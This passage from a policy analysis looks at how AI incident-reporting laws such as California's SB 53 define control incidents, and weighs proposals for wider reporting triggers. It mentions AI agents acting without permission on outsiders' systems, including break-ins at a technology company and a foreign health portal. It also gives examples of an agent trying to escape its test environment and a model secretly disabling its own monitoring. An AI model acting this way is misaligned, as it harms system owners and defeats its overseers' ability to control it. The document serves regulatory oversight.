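The definition of a control incident excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the agent was then following instructions, even if they came from the wrong person. It also excludes the theft of a model's weights by a human. A law based on this definition would therefore need separate triggers for theft and misuse. The word "significant" is also vague, and the guidance leaves a scale for scoring severity to future work.

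The guidance is voluntary too, although the White House told companies in the same month that notification was compulsory. The guidance lists ten practices. Coordinating with affected parties, which would have helped the Australians, is eighth, and "Notify Government" is ninth.

### Proposals for a wider trigger

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations. It recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The most serious cases would require independent investigation. Rules would specify which data developers must preserve and make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. Developers would also have to plan repairs, officials would check that the repairs were made, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry. The brief also recommends trialling safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

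Including near misses would make the biggest difference. SB 53 already covers internal use, and its reporting form includes a question about it, but the law's requirement for injury or mass harm excludes most internal incidents. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it, the developer learns nearly as much about the model as OpenAI did in July, without anyone being attacked.

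Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, because a victim that can't identify an agent doesn't know whom to call to stop it. The public waited five days to learn whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility in July, and California sued it four months later. Other developers may conclude that they should say as little as possible, which makes the design of a safe harbour more important. A good compromise would stop officials and plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, but let them sue on evidence they obtained in other ways. Protecting companies that report incidents from all claims would be worse, because victims would have to pay for the damage.

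OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but now wants the law to go further. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. This would address a weakness in every law in the first table, because the deadlines start only when a developer discovers or has reason to suspect an incident. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a warning from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, that the cost could create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals. One possible solution is to limit the monitoring duty to large developers, using a revenue threshold like the one in SB 53.

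California cannot easily widen the definition without a new law. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review only three definitions each year: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it may be able to clarify the terms sooner. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop safety rules that revive parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024.

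### Would wider triggers flood regulators?

One objection to a wider trigger is that it would produce too many reports. In September 2026, developers and outside researchers were already examining tens of thousands of unrequested actions by AI agents, many of which might count as control incidents or near misses. Wei and Heim's working definition is even broader. It includes any event that could have caused harm but did not, so it could cover almost any mistake by an agent with access to real systems.

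Arnold and Llerena reply that the range of incidents companies must report should depend on how much work each report takes. The range can be wide if companies only have to send a brief notice, and officials can then ask for details about the few incidents that worry them. For less urgent incidents, they suggest periodic reports that companies could anonymise and combine. Nuclear plants already have different reporting deadlines depending on urgency.

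In each of the five incidents, an AI agent acted without permission on a system that belonged to somebody outside the company testing it. A law could make this the threshold for reporting and require a notice to both the regulator and the system's owner within, say, 72 hours. Nobody would first have to decide whether the agent had deceived anyone or how close it had come to causing a catastrophe. If a developer found 20,000 unrequested actions in a quarter and one in 200 had affected an outsider, it would send 100 short notices and report the other 19,900 as totals, sorted by type.

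This line would leave out some dangerous incidents, such as a model that secretly disabled its own monitoring but never left the company's computers. The law would therefore need a second immediate trigger for failures of essential safeguards. Even so, two fairly clear triggers would be easier to apply than the four in the state laws.

Somebody would still have to sort the notices. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, lists this among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also advises the state to get enough information about serious incidents, improve its ability to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The advice may have some influence because one of the guide's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports.

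### What the known incidents leave out

These five cases are a biased sample, so designing a law only around them would be a mistake. GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators. An incident was more likely to become known if it affected an organisation with good security staff, or if the developer was willing to admit it. When an agent misbehaved entirely within its developer's systems, there was no outside victim to notice. Such incidents could be much more common than break-ins, and are the most likely to affect automated research.

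All five cases also involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Their agents may misbehave more often, but it is equally possible that the two companies look harder for misbehavior or disclose more of it. California's first annual summary of incident reports, due from January 2027, will not settle the question because it will count only incidents that fell within the law's definition. It could correctly show none for a year in which AI agents broke into a technology company and a foreign government's health portal.
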